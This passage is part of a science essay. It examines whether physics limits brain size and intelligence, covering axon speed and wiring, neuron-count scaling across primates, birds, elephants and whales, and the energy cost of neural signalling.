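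Balasubramanian's figure, that doubling an axon's width makes its signals 40 per cent faster, applies to bare axons. Cochrane and colleagues assume that speed grows with the square root of volume in all axons. This is right for myelinated axons, but a bare axon needs 16 times the volume to double its speed, not four. Myelin can't be added to every bare axon, because it would cover the places where local axons form synapses, and on very thin axons its benefit doesn't justify the space it takes up.

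Even in white matter, thickening every axon soon stops helping. Suppose all the axons there became k times as fast, starting from a brain with 35 per cent white matter. Each would need k² times the cross-section and would also have to be longer, because the brain would expand. If the brain became r times as wide, its new volume would be

r³ = 0.65 + 0.35k²r

and a signal would take r/k times as long to cross it. Doubling the speed of the axons would make the brain 2.6 times as large and cut the delay by just under a third. (The gain in speed is then 46 per cent. The figure of close to 60 per cent worked out earlier for the same change left out the extra length of the axons.) Making the axons ten times as fast would make the brain about 200 times as large and cut the delay by 41 per cent. No amount of thickening could do better, because r/k always stays above the square root of 0.35, which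 is 0.59.

Brains thicken only a few of their axons. Wang, Shultz and colleagues compared mammals from shrews to whales in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (2008). Small brains have many thin, unmyelinated axons, which are compact but slow and use a lot of energy for their size. Larger brains have a greater share of thick, myelinated axons. The fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Crossing 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds requires a speed of 30 metres per second. That takes a fibre about 5 micrometres wide, which fills as much space as 25 fibres 1 micrometre wide. Wang and colleagues also calculated, from axon sizes and the cortex's energy use, that cortical axons could fire at most about seven times per second on average. They suggest that slow, unmyelinated axons carry information in how often they fire rather than in the exact timing of each spike,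 which would make the timing errors in Faisal and Laughlin's simulations less harmful.

*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, which measured fibres in three human brains and a macaque's, reports that earlier comparisons of species found mostly similar axon widths, with a few axons much thicker in large brains. It also suggests that slow conduction may have uses of its own. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) reports that human fibres linking neighbouring areas are thinner and have less myelin than those that run long distances. This saves space, and short fibres can be slower because one 3 centimetres long needs only a fifth of the speed of one 15 centimetres long to deliver its signal in the same time.

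Speed may not be the main reason for thick axons. In 2009 Perge and colleagues found that firing rates in the optic nerve seem to rise with axon width, and that doubling the information an axon carries takes more than twice the space and energy. They concluded that thick axons serve to carry more information per second, not to deliver it sooner. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* cites their work for the point that thin axons carry more information for their volume. *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters* also explains the mix of widths by how much information a whole bundle can carry. However, the optic nerve is short, and a delay that hardly matters there could matter more between opposite ends of a human brain.

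### How much of the brain should be wire

Grey matter involves the same trade-off between faster wires and longer distances. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an analysis by Dmitri Chklovskii and his colleagues, who worked out what share of grey matter should be wire (axons and dendrites) to minimize local delays.

Suppose that cell bodies, synapses and everything else except wire need a fixed volume, and that wire fills a share w of the total. The total volume is then proportional to 1/(1 − w), and the length of each wire to the cube root of that. The wire's volume divided by its length gives its cross-section, and by the square-root rule speed grows with the fourth root of the cross-section. Dividing length by speed gives a delay proportional to

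1 / (w^(1/4) × (1 − w)^(1/6))

This is smallest when w is exactly three fifths. The share in real grey matter is about 60 per cent.

The match is striking, but the delay changes little with the share of wire. By the same formula, local signals would take only about 3 per cent longer if wire filled 40 per cent of the tissue, and about 4 per cent longer at 80 per cent. Either evolution responded to very small differences in delay or something else, such as the energy that wiring uses, also favours a share near 60 per cent.

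The formula also shows how little thinner wiring would achieve. If every wire in the grey matter shrank to a third of its width, the average cortical axon would be at the noise limit. The tissue would shrink to about 45 per cent of its volume, so more than twice as many neurons would fit in the same space. But a bare axon a third as wide is only 58 per cent as fast, so local signals would take about a third longer despite the shorter distances, and their timing errors would be larger. Such a brain might be more intelligent than ours, since the extra neurons could outweigh the slower signals, but miniaturisation could not multiply the number of neurons many times over.

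White matter follows a different rule because it connects distant parts of the brain. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) explains why it grows faster than grey matter, a pattern Hofman also found. If each cubic millimetre of grey matter sends out the same number of long axons, their number is proportional to grey-matter volume, G. Their average length is proportional to the brain's width, or G to the power 1/3. If the axons keep the same thickness, white-matter volume is therefore proportional to G to the power 4/3. Larger brains also have a slightly thicker cortex, so they have less cortical surface per unit of grey-matter volume. If the number of long axons depends on surface area instead of volume, the exponent falls by about 0.10, to 1.23. Measurements of 59 mammal species, from tiny to very large, give the same value. Ten times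 as much grey matter therefore comes with about 17 times as much white matter.

*White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals separately and found that white matter does not grow with grey matter in the same way in all of them. This counts against a single rule for all mammals, which would suggest that every brain saves wire in the same way. Because the rule within primates may be different, forecasts for a much larger human brain are less certain than the close fit across 59 species suggests.

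### Why larger brains divide into specialised parts

In the 1990s the neuroscientist James Ringo argued that large brains have to specialise. If every neuron connected directly to the same share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that two neurons within a column of cortex a millimetre wide have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, while for distant neurons the chance is about one in a million. If the higher chance applied to any two of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, each neuron would need 160 million connections, rather than the 10,000 or so it has. As a brain grows, each neuron therefore connects directly to a smaller share of the others, which helps to explain the tightly connected modules that Fox described.

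Ringo and his colleagues also argued that signal delays may explain why the halves of the human brain specialise in different tasks. Delays increase with brain size because most axons do not thicken in proportion, as *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* explains. A task that requires many rapid exchanges would therefore be faster within one half of the brain than between the two. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, on axons in mice, and *How axon and dendrite branching are guided*, on the shapes of neurons, also describe this explanation as plausible.

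Connections between distant brain areas also weaken as brains get larger. *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* (2016) found that they are fewer and much weaker in macaques than in mice. It predicts that they could be very weak in the human cortex, which might make people more vulnerable to disorders in which brain areas become disconnected, such as Alzheimer's disease.

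None of this sets a maximum size. By Cochrane and colleagues' arithmetic, a signal could in principle reach a trillion neurons in three steps, about 60 times as many as the human cortex has. Real connections are mostly local, so paths are longer, but a cortex with ten times as many neurons would not need ten times as many steps. Specialisation also has to be weighed against what the extra neurons add. Human brains are larger and more specialised than macaque brains and have longer delays, yet humans are much more intelligent. Given Ringo's argument, a much larger brain would probably be slower at tasks that involve all of it, but it would not necessarily be worse at thinking.

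### Whether the parts are in the right places

Laughlin and Sejnowski described the layout of nervous systems as very economical. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons in 11 clusters, and the clusters could be arranged in about 40 million orders. A search of these orders found none that used less wiring than the real one. Laughlin and Sejnowski reported that the areas of the mammalian cortex are also placed to keep the axons between them short.

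*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006) used more extensive data and reached the opposite conclusion. A computer search found arrangements that would cut the total wire by 48 per cent in the worm and by 32 per cent among 95 areas of the macaque cortex. The two findings about the worm are compatible if single neurons are badly placed but clusters are not. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (2023) applied a similar test to brain scans of 280 people aged 22 to 30 and found that every brain's layout used more wire than necessary.

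Kaiser and Hilgetag stress that long connections let signals pass through fewer areas. This is a good reason to have long connections, but it doesn't explain the areas' positions, since moving an area while keeping its connections leaves the number of steps unchanged. Other restrictions may explain the positions. For example, a brain has to grow from an embryo, and areas on a continuous folded sheet cannot simply change places. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* also reports simulations of signals passing between regions and concludes that the present layout supports patterns of activity that help thinking.

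The possible saving is therefore an upper estimate. If the macaque figure applied to humans and nothing else restricted the layout, the average connection between areas would be about a third shorter. White matter would also shrink by about a third, which would free about 11 per cent of the brain's volume. If axons kept their present speed, a brain with this layout could grow to about three times the human volume before signals between areas took as long, on average, as they do in ours.

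## What neuron counts in primates, birds and whales show

People who argue about larger brains usually assume that a larger brain would hold more neurons. How many more depends on the kind of animal, and weight alone can be very misleading. Scientific American points out that a cow's brain weighs over 100 times as much as a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Cows and horses have brains four or five times as heavy as a macaque's, yet Herculano-Houzel thinks anyone who watches these animals can see that the monkeys are more inventive. Biologists long tried to solve this problem by adjusting brain weight for body size. Since 2005 they have had a quick way to count neurons.

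### Adjusting for body size

A bigger body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, so part of a large animal's brain may do routine work that has little to do with intelligence. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly with body mass to the power 3/4. A muskrat's body is 16 times as heavy as a mouse's, but its brain is only about eight times as heavy. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, uses this pattern to set the expected brain mass. For an animal with brain mass E and body mass P, it is:

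EQ = E / (k × P^(3/4))

The constant k is set so that an animal with exactly the expected brain mass scores 1. Humans score about 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. Harry Jerison popularised the quotient in 1973, and it remains useful for extinct animals because it can be calculated from just a skull and an estimate of body weight. Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025) calculated it from casts of the brain cavities of fossil and living species in *Digitized endocasts and brains*.

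The EQ ranks humans first, as most people would expect, but it also ranks capuchins above gorillas and gives the African elephant 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. One reason for these odd results is that the EQ is a ratio. Two animals with an EQ of 2 both have brains twice as heavy as expected for their body size. If one brain weighs 10 grams and the other a kilogram, the first is 5 grams heavier than expected and the second 500 grams, and the larger surplus presumably contains many more neurons.

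The score also depends on which animals are used for comparison. Herculano-Houzel reports that the human brain is seven to eight times the size expected from mammals in general, but only about three times the size expected from monkeys and apes. Compared with a sample of primates that left out the great apes, it was within 10 per cent of the expected size. She infers that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, and that the human brain is about the size expected for a primate of our weight.

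### Dissolving a brain to count its neurons

The older way to count neurons, called stereology, is to cut thin slices of brain, count the cells at a sample of sites under a microscope and scale up. Neuron density varies across the brain, so a count from too few sites can be badly wrong. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the brain into a uniform liquid.

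Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe how they count brain cells. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each one in a glass tube with detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and a dye that sticks to DNA makes the nuclei glow. Each brain cell normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, then count them in four tiny samples. If a sample of a ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 200 nuclei, then 50 millilitres contain 100 million. A second stain marks a protein found in the nuclei of neurons but not of other cells. If it marks 40 of every 100 nuclei, the block had 40 million neurons.

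The method misses the few types of neuron that lack this protein. It also destroys the connections between cells, and it counts a neuron with a hundred synapses the same as one with ten thousand.

### Why primates fit more neurons into a brain

Counts from many species give a neuronal scaling rule for each group of animals, which relates brain mass, M, to the number of neurons, N:

M ∝ N^a

Brain mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power a, which Herculano-Houzel gives as 1.550 for rodents and 1.056 for primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate's only about 11 times. Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, while primate neurons stay about the same size. The difference is greater in the cortex, where the same increase makes the tissue 55 times as heavy in rodents and 12 times in primates.

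| Brain of 1.5 kilograms | Neurons in total (billions) | In the cortex (billions) | In the cerebellum (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a rodent | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted for a primate | 93 | 25 | 61 |
| Human | 86 | 16 | 69 |

By the rodent rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms, more than four times as much as the sperm whale's, the largest brain of any animal. (Scientific American's figure of 45 kilograms assumes 100 billion neurons.) This estimate applies the rule far beyond the range of living rodents, since the largest, the capybara, has only 1.6 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use a more recent rule, based on several groups of mammals other than primates, with an exponent of 1.29. They calculate that a brain of 2.7 kilograms should have 38.7 billion neurons. Extended to 86 billion, the same rule gives about 7.5 kilograms, slightly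 less than a sperm whale's brain. A primate brain with that many neurons is still much lighter, by a factor of five under this rule and more than twenty under the rodent rule.

A primate brain with twice as many neurons as ours would weigh about 3.1 kilograms by Herculano-Houzel's rule. The newer exponent for primates, 1.13, gives 3.3 kilograms. These weights correspond to volumes of 3,000 to 3,200 cubic centimetres, below the 3,500 at which Hofman expects processing capacity to peak. He also predicts that white matter would make up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain, compared with about a third of ours.

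The human brain has 92 per cent of the neurons predicted for a primate brain of its weight, and Herculano-Houzel concludes that it is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. This describes the total well but the cortex less well, since the cortex has over a third fewer neurons than predicted. The total of 86 billion is also uncertain. Goriely puts the true average between 73 and 99 billion, and Herculano-Houzel notes that other laboratories' counts of the cortex and cerebellum would add up to more than 120 billion. All of these totals are far above the 12 billion predicted for a rodent brain of the same weight, so the uncertainty doesn't undermine the main finding, but it does make it impossible to say whether humans follow the primate rule closely or only roughly.

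The primate rule for the cortex is also imprecise. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* gives the exponent for cortical volume as between 0.78 and 1.16. Doubling the number of neurons in the cortex could therefore multiply its volume by 1.7 to 2.2. If the human shortfall means that the largest primate brains gain cortical neurons more slowly than smaller ones, even 2.2 could be too low.

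### Denser packing in birds

A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain. This comparison comes from Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), which announced the first systematic count of neurons in birds. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports the counts for 28 species, from the zebra finch to the emu. On average, parrots and songbirds had twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

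Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals and does comparable work in birds. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculated from the same counts that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum. In mammals the ratio is 0.26.

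Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, extended the comparison to reptiles. They counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 more species of birds, and added published figures for a total of 251 species. Birds have on average 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body weight, and mammals have 20 times as many. Bird brains are only six times as heavy as that reptile's, and mammal brains eight times, which means much of the increase came from packing neurons more densely. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, while a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has 164 million.

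Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes in the relationship between body size and neuron number in more than 300 million years of evolution. The changes occurred in early birds, in early mammals, in primates, and in a group they call core land birds, which includes parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks. The researchers infer that neuron numbers are usually under strong constraints. But the changes also show that a rule can hold for a whole group of animals without being a general limit on neuron numbers, since a limit estimated from reptiles alone would be far too low.

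No known bird has a brain as large as a human's, so estimates of how many neurons one would contain depend on how density changes with size. If birds kept their twofold advantage in neuron density over primates, a forebrain the size of the human cortex would hold 32 billion neurons instead of 16 billion. The number would be much higher if density did not fall as the brain grew. A capuchin has about 71 million neurons per gram of brain, so a parrot brain of the same weight should have about 142 million per gram. At that density, a 1.5-kilogram brain would contain 213 billion neurons. If they were divided between pallium and cerebellum as in parrots, about 130 billion would be in the pallium, eight times as many as in the human cortex.

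Even the lower figure is open to doubt. In the model that best fits Kverková and colleagues' data, the number of neurons in the whole brain follows the same rule with brain size in core land birds as in monkeys and apes. By that rule, a bird brain the size of a human's would have about as many neurons as ours, though more of them would be in the pallium.

Wiring is a further obstacle. If each neuron kept its present share of long axons, at their present length and thickness, 32 billion cortical neurons would need twice as much white matter as we have, or about 70 per cent of the brain's volume. With 130 billion, the white matter would be almost three times the size of the whole brain. The synapses would also be hard to fit, because at 10,000 per neuron, 130 billion neurons would have eight times as many synapses as our cortex has, in the same space.

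A human-sized brain could therefore reach the higher densities only if each neuron had fewer synapses and fewer or thinner long axons. A macaw may manage with less wiring per neuron because no two parts of its brain are more than a few centimetres apart. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that send long fibres across the mammalian cortex, and so need more neurons for the same computation. This probably overstates the difference, since distant parts of a bird's forebrain also exchange signals. But if the paper is even partly right, a bird neuron contributes less computation than a human one, and counting the two as equal exaggerates how much our brains could gain from denser packing.

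### Elephants and whales

Intelligence does not seem to depend on the total number of neurons, since elephants have more than people but are less intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant. Its brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and contained 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of ours.

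Most mammals have around four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while this elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. They conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than the number in the whole brain. That is plausible, but they had earlier proposed using the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, and this elephant had more of those than humans do.

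Researchers who used stereology reported about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale. The pilot whale's count would be more than twice the human one, but nobody has shown that pilot whales are more intelligent than people. Either the counts were wrong or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

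Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues checked the minke whale's count by dissolving the right half of one animal's brain and counting its neurons. Doubling the result gave 57.5 billion neurons for the whole brain. Only 3.2 billion of these were in the cortex, a quarter of the earlier figure. They think the stereological studies sampled too little tissue. Whales are close relatives of cattle, pigs and other hoofed animals, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that these hoofed animals have much larger brains than primates with similar numbers of neurons. The same research group had used the scaling rule for hoofed animals to predict that the pilot whale has only about 3 billion cortical neurons, even though its cortex is twice as large as ours.

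The new count has weaknesses. It comes from half of one brain, and Herculano-Houzel, whose theory the high counts contradicted, co-authored the study. It also depends on the stain for neurons working as well in whales as in other mammals, but the stain would have had to miss three quarters of the neurons in the cortex for the old figure to be right. Because of the new count, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) withdrew an argument that had used the high whale counts as evidence against relying on neuron counts. No one has yet counted the pilot whale's neurons in the same way, so its number remains uncertain.

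### Whether large brains have converged on one size

Some people argue online that whales, elephants and humans are evidence of a ceiling. They say the three lineages evolved large brains separately and all stopped at between 100 and 200 billion neurons. In their view, humans must be close to the limit because slow signals would make any larger brain useless.

Neuron counts in large brains do not converge on one value. The minke whale has 57 billion neurons, humans have about 86 billion and the African elephant has 257 billion, a range of more than fourfold. Counts for the cortex alone vary about fivefold, with humans having the most and the minke whale the fewest. Brain weights do not converge either, ranging from 1.5 kilograms in humans to 2.7 in the minke whale and almost 8 in sperm whales.

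If signal delay were the common limit, the largest brains should at least be similar in width, because delay depends on distance. But assuming similar shapes, an elephant's brain is about 1.5 times as wide as a human's, and a sperm whale's about 1.75 times. These larger brains evidently work well enough for the animals to survive, but that doesn't prove a brain of that size could think as quickly as a human one, since animals that large may not need to react as fast.

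These brains may also have stopped growing for unrelated reasons. Paul Manger, one of the researchers who studied the minke whale, has proposed that whales evolved large brains in response to colder oceans, to keep their neurons working despite losing heat to the water. Others think that complex social lives favoured larger brains. If Manger is right, the size of a whale's brain reflects heat loss and is weak evidence of how much intelligence neurons can support.

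### Whether more neurons mean more intelligence

Roth's view that intelligence tracks the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their signals goes back to a 2005 review he wrote with Ursula Dicke. They estimated 11.5 billion cortical neurons in humans and about 11 billion in both the African elephant and the false killer whale. Number alone could hardly explain the difference in intelligence, so their emphasis on speed made sense. But these estimates came from multiplying the volume of the cortex by the neuron density in a few places. Counts made with the fractionator put the human number at about three times the elephant's, which leaves less of the difference to be explained by speed.

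Signal speed probably still matters. Roth told Scientific American that elephants and whales are at a disadvantage because signals take longer to travel between their widely spaced neurons. A primate brain with twice our neurons would have the same problem to a smaller degree. It would be about 28 per cent wider than ours, so signals would take 28 per cent longer to cross it if they travelled at the same speed.

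The best test of neuron number so far comes from birds. In a 2022 paper, Daniel Sol and his colleagues compared neuron counts with records of feeding innovations in the wild, such as a species eating a new food. Species with more neurons in the pallium had more innovations, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The team also accounted for similarities between related species, so that a few large families weren't counted as dozens of independent cases. Caspar and colleagues know of no other study that did this using measured neuron counts. They point out that relative measures also predicted innovation, and that the result may not extend to other animals or other abilities.

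Neuron counts match test results less well when birds are compared with apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar test performance in the two groups, yet gorillas and orangutans have about 8 billion neurons in the cortex, several times as many as ravens have in the pallium. Either the tests miss much of what apes can do, or ravens get more from each neuron. Either way, it is risky to predict intelligence from neuron count alone.

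Caspar and colleagues also found that forebrain neuron number rises with body mass, which explains about 80 per cent of the variation among mammals, about 90 per cent among primates and 60 per cent among birds. They suggest that larger bodies need some of these neurons for sensing and movement, so a higher count does not necessarily bring more intelligence. Gorillas are heavier than people but have about half as many cortical neurons, so body mass cannot fully explain neuron number.

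The two sides have disagreed most strongly over *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated its forebrain neurons from casts of the skull cavity and proposed that it shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar and his colleagues rejected this in 2024 because the brain fills only part of the cavity in many reptiles, which makes its size uncertain, and because nobody knows which scaling rule applied to dinosaurs. They also argued that even a correct count would not be enough to infer behaviour. Another group, led by Jensen, defended forebrain neuron number as the best available predictor of mental ability in living birds and mammals, but agreed that the estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to use. The dispute therefore has little bearing on living animals whose neurons researchers have counted, but it is a reason for caution about using a predicted neuron count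 to forecast how some future human brain would think.

Experiments within a species avoid many of these problems, because the animals have the same brain layout and similar bodies. Caspar and colleagues describe two. Guppies from lines bred for different brain sizes differ in neuron number, and those with more neurons do better in tests. But in laboratory mice, researchers found no link between neuron number and test performance.

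### Beyond the human count

The evidence from primates gives no sign that the human brain has reached the limit of the primate design. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a 4.2-kilogram brain that followed the primate rule would have 241 billion neurons, 62 billion of them in the cortex. The rule overestimates the number of neurons in the human cortex by more than half. If it were off by the same proportion here, the larger brain would have about 40 billion neurons in its cortex, still two and a half times as many as ours. It would also be lighter than the elephant brain in this study, which weighed 4.6 kilograms.

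*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limited neuron numbers in the other great apes, and that our ancestors overcame this shortage. If so, the human count reflects how much brain our ancestors could feed. It would then be a fitness optimum and provide little evidence about the neural limit.

The effect of the extra neurons is much less certain. Balasubramanian expects each addition to bring less than the last. Herculano-Houzel suspects that, at least so far, each has brought more, because neurons work in combination and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. She notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but that the step from gorillas to humans may have added far more ability than the step from baboons to gorillas.

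She thinks the intelligence curve I(n) may still have been getting steeper as brains approached human size. If she is right, intelligence could rise far above the human level. But much of the visible gap between people and gorillas comes from language and from knowledge accumulated over many generations, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of having three times the neurons. The number of combinations also overstates the gain from extra neurons, because most combinations do nothing useful.

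Comparisons between species cannot settle this disagreement. If the count for the minke whale is right and the pilot whale turns out to be similar, no living animal has more cortical neurons than we do, so the data would end at the human brain and could not show any levelling off beyond it.

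## What the brain spends its energy on

A brain with more neurons, or more active ones, would need more energy. The human brain uses about 16 watts, most of it for signaling. Estimates of where that power goes help distinguish limits on what neurons can do from limits set by how much food our ancestors could get.

### The price of a signal

A resting neuron has little sodium inside it and a lot of potassium, while the fluid around it has the opposite. When a channel in the membrane opens, ions flow from the side where they are plentiful, which takes no energy. The neuron uses energy afterwards, when pumps in the membrane push the ions back. Each pump cycle moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and uses one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from sugar. Mitochondria make most of this ATP. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, about a fifth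 of the oxygen they consume produces no ATP because their membranes leak.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up the ATP that signals require in a rat's cortex. An average neuron there has 4 centimetres of axon, counting all the branches, and a single spike takes at least 236 million sodium ions to change the voltage along that length. The cell body and dendrites raise the minimum to 288 million. But potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering, so the two partly cancel and more sodium has to flow in. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied the minimum by four to allow for this, a factor taken from the giant axon of the squid. Pumping out the resulting 1.15 billion ions takes 384 million molecules of ATP.

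The spike then reaches about 8,000 synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a packet of glutamate, the main chemical that excites other neurons. For each packet, cells use 164,000 molecules of ATP. The receiving cell uses 140,000 of those, mostly to pump out the ions that glutamate let in. The 2,000 packets together take 328 million molecules, slightly less than the spike itself. Ions also leak across the membrane between spikes, and keeping a neuron and its supporting cells at their resting voltages takes 444 million molecules per second.

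At an average of four spikes per second, signaling uses 3.3 billion molecules of ATP per neuron per second, or 30 micromoles per gram of tissue per minute. Attwell and Laughlin allowed another 10 micromoles for upkeep unrelated to signaling. The sum, 40, is near the middle of the range measured in rat cortex, 33 to 50.

The factor of four turned out to be too high for mammals. Recordings from the main excitatory neurons of the cortex showed that only 24 per cent more sodium enters than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the shares with the new value in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

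| Use of signalling energy in rat cortex | 2001 (%) | 2012 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47 | 21 |
| Currents and other responses in receiving cells | 34 | 50 |
| Resting voltage | 13 | 20 |
| Releasing glutamate | 3 | 5 |
| Recycling glutamate | 3 | 4 |

Synapses therefore replaced spikes as the largest user of energy. Other evidence also supports a larger share for synapses. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that the early energy budgets also assumed too low a chance of glutamate release, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that they underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets.

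The correction lowered the estimate for signals from 30 to about 20 micromoles, which leaves more for upkeep. Howarth and colleagues think upkeep could take anywhere from a quarter to a half of the total. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), Engl, Jolivet and colleagues blocked one upkeep process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats used the most oxygen, while making proteins used little.

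These results put mammalian neurons near a limit in one narrow sense. A spike in the cortex already lets in almost as little sodium as the neuron's membrane allows, and removing the excess would save only about 4 per cent of the energy spent on signals. Any large saving would have to come from smaller neurons, fewer spikes or synapses that use less energy.

The cerebellum divides its energy differently. Howarth and colleagues calculated that it spends 54 per cent of its signalling energy on maintaining resting voltages, because its billions of tiny granule cells have long axons that leak constantly. Each Purkinje cell, the large neuron that sends out the cerebellum's results, uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell. But granule cells are so numerous that they use 67 per cent of the energy and Purkinje cells only 15 per cent, so most of the energy goes to handling input.

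### How few neurons can be active

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how many spikes the human cortex's energy supply can support. Human cortical neurons have longer axons and more synapses than a rat's, so he estimated that each spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as much as in a rat. He calculated the total supply from the cortex's sugar consumption and assigned half of it to the ion pumps, because blocking them cuts a brain's energy use by about half. Maintaining resting voltages takes about three quarters of the pumps' share. That leaves about an eighth of the cortex's energy for spikes, enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron.

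A strongly active neuron may fire 10 spikes in a fifth of a second. Lennie estimated that the cortex could support that rate in only one neuron in 312 at any moment, even if all the others were silent.

Lennie's figure is probably too low. He used the squid's factor of four, and replacing it with the mammalian value raises the average rate to about 0.22 spikes per second. *The restless brain* reports estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy is used for signalling driven by spikes, though it advises caution about them. At Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike, that share would support 0.7 to 1 spikes per second. Measurements of how fast the awake human cortex recycles glutamate suggest a similar rate, about 1.2. Lennie got 0.94 when he chose every uncertain value to keep the energy per spike low. Even at 1.2 spikes per second, no more than one neuron in 40 could be strongly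 active at once.

The brain's energy supply also changes little from moment to moment. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) describes a review of brain scans confirming that hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Energy use in individual areas varies much more. Sugar consumption in the visual cortex, for example, rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that if 3 per cent of the neurons in busy areas were strongly active, less than 10 per cent of the cortex could be busy at once. He suggested that attention exists partly to decide which areas get the energy.

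This limit applies to a brain with a fixed energy supply, and a larger supply would raise it. By Lennie's figures, ten times as many spikes in the cortex would need about 8 more watts, or 170 calories a day, roughly two slices of bread. If spikes account for 70 per cent of the energy, the same increase would need about 45 more watts, or 900 calories a day. Either increase would require more food, as would the higher-energy brain Fox imagined, but that is not a physical limit. Extra spikes would not necessarily make a brain more intelligent, though, because codes that use few spikes can carry a great deal of information.

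### Sparse codes

In a sparse code, only a small share of the neurons are active at once. Attwell and Laughlin illustrated its advantage with an animal that has to tell 100 situations apart. The animal could use 100 neurons, one for each situation. If a pair of active neurons represented each situation, 15 neurons would be enough, because they form 105 different pairs. With groups of three, the animal would need only 10 neurons, which form 120 groups.

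Suppose each neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and another 6.4 when it fires four times per second, as in Attwell and Laughlin's budget. The single-neuron code, with one of 100 neurons active, then uses 100 + 6.4, or about 106 units. Firing pairs from 15 neurons uses 15 + 12.8, or about 28, and firing groups of three from 10 neurons uses 10 + 19.2, or about 29. Pairs use the least energy because they require far fewer neurons than the single-neuron code and fewer active neurons than groups of three. The more energy spikes use relative to rest, the smaller the most efficient share of active neurons becomes. Lennie estimates that this share is between 1 and 4 per cent in human cortex.

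A sparse code does not leave the brain short of things to represent. If each neuron is either active or silent and a share p are active, their pattern can carry at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per neuron. With half of them active, H is 1. With one in 312 active, it is about 0.03, so the sparse code carries 3 per cent of the information with 0.6 per cent of the active neurons. In a cortex of 16 billion neurons, that is still about 500 million bits in a single pattern. Real patterns carry less because neurons that work together are not independent, but energy is clearly not what stops a person from having more kinds of thought.

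### Why better signals cost more per bit

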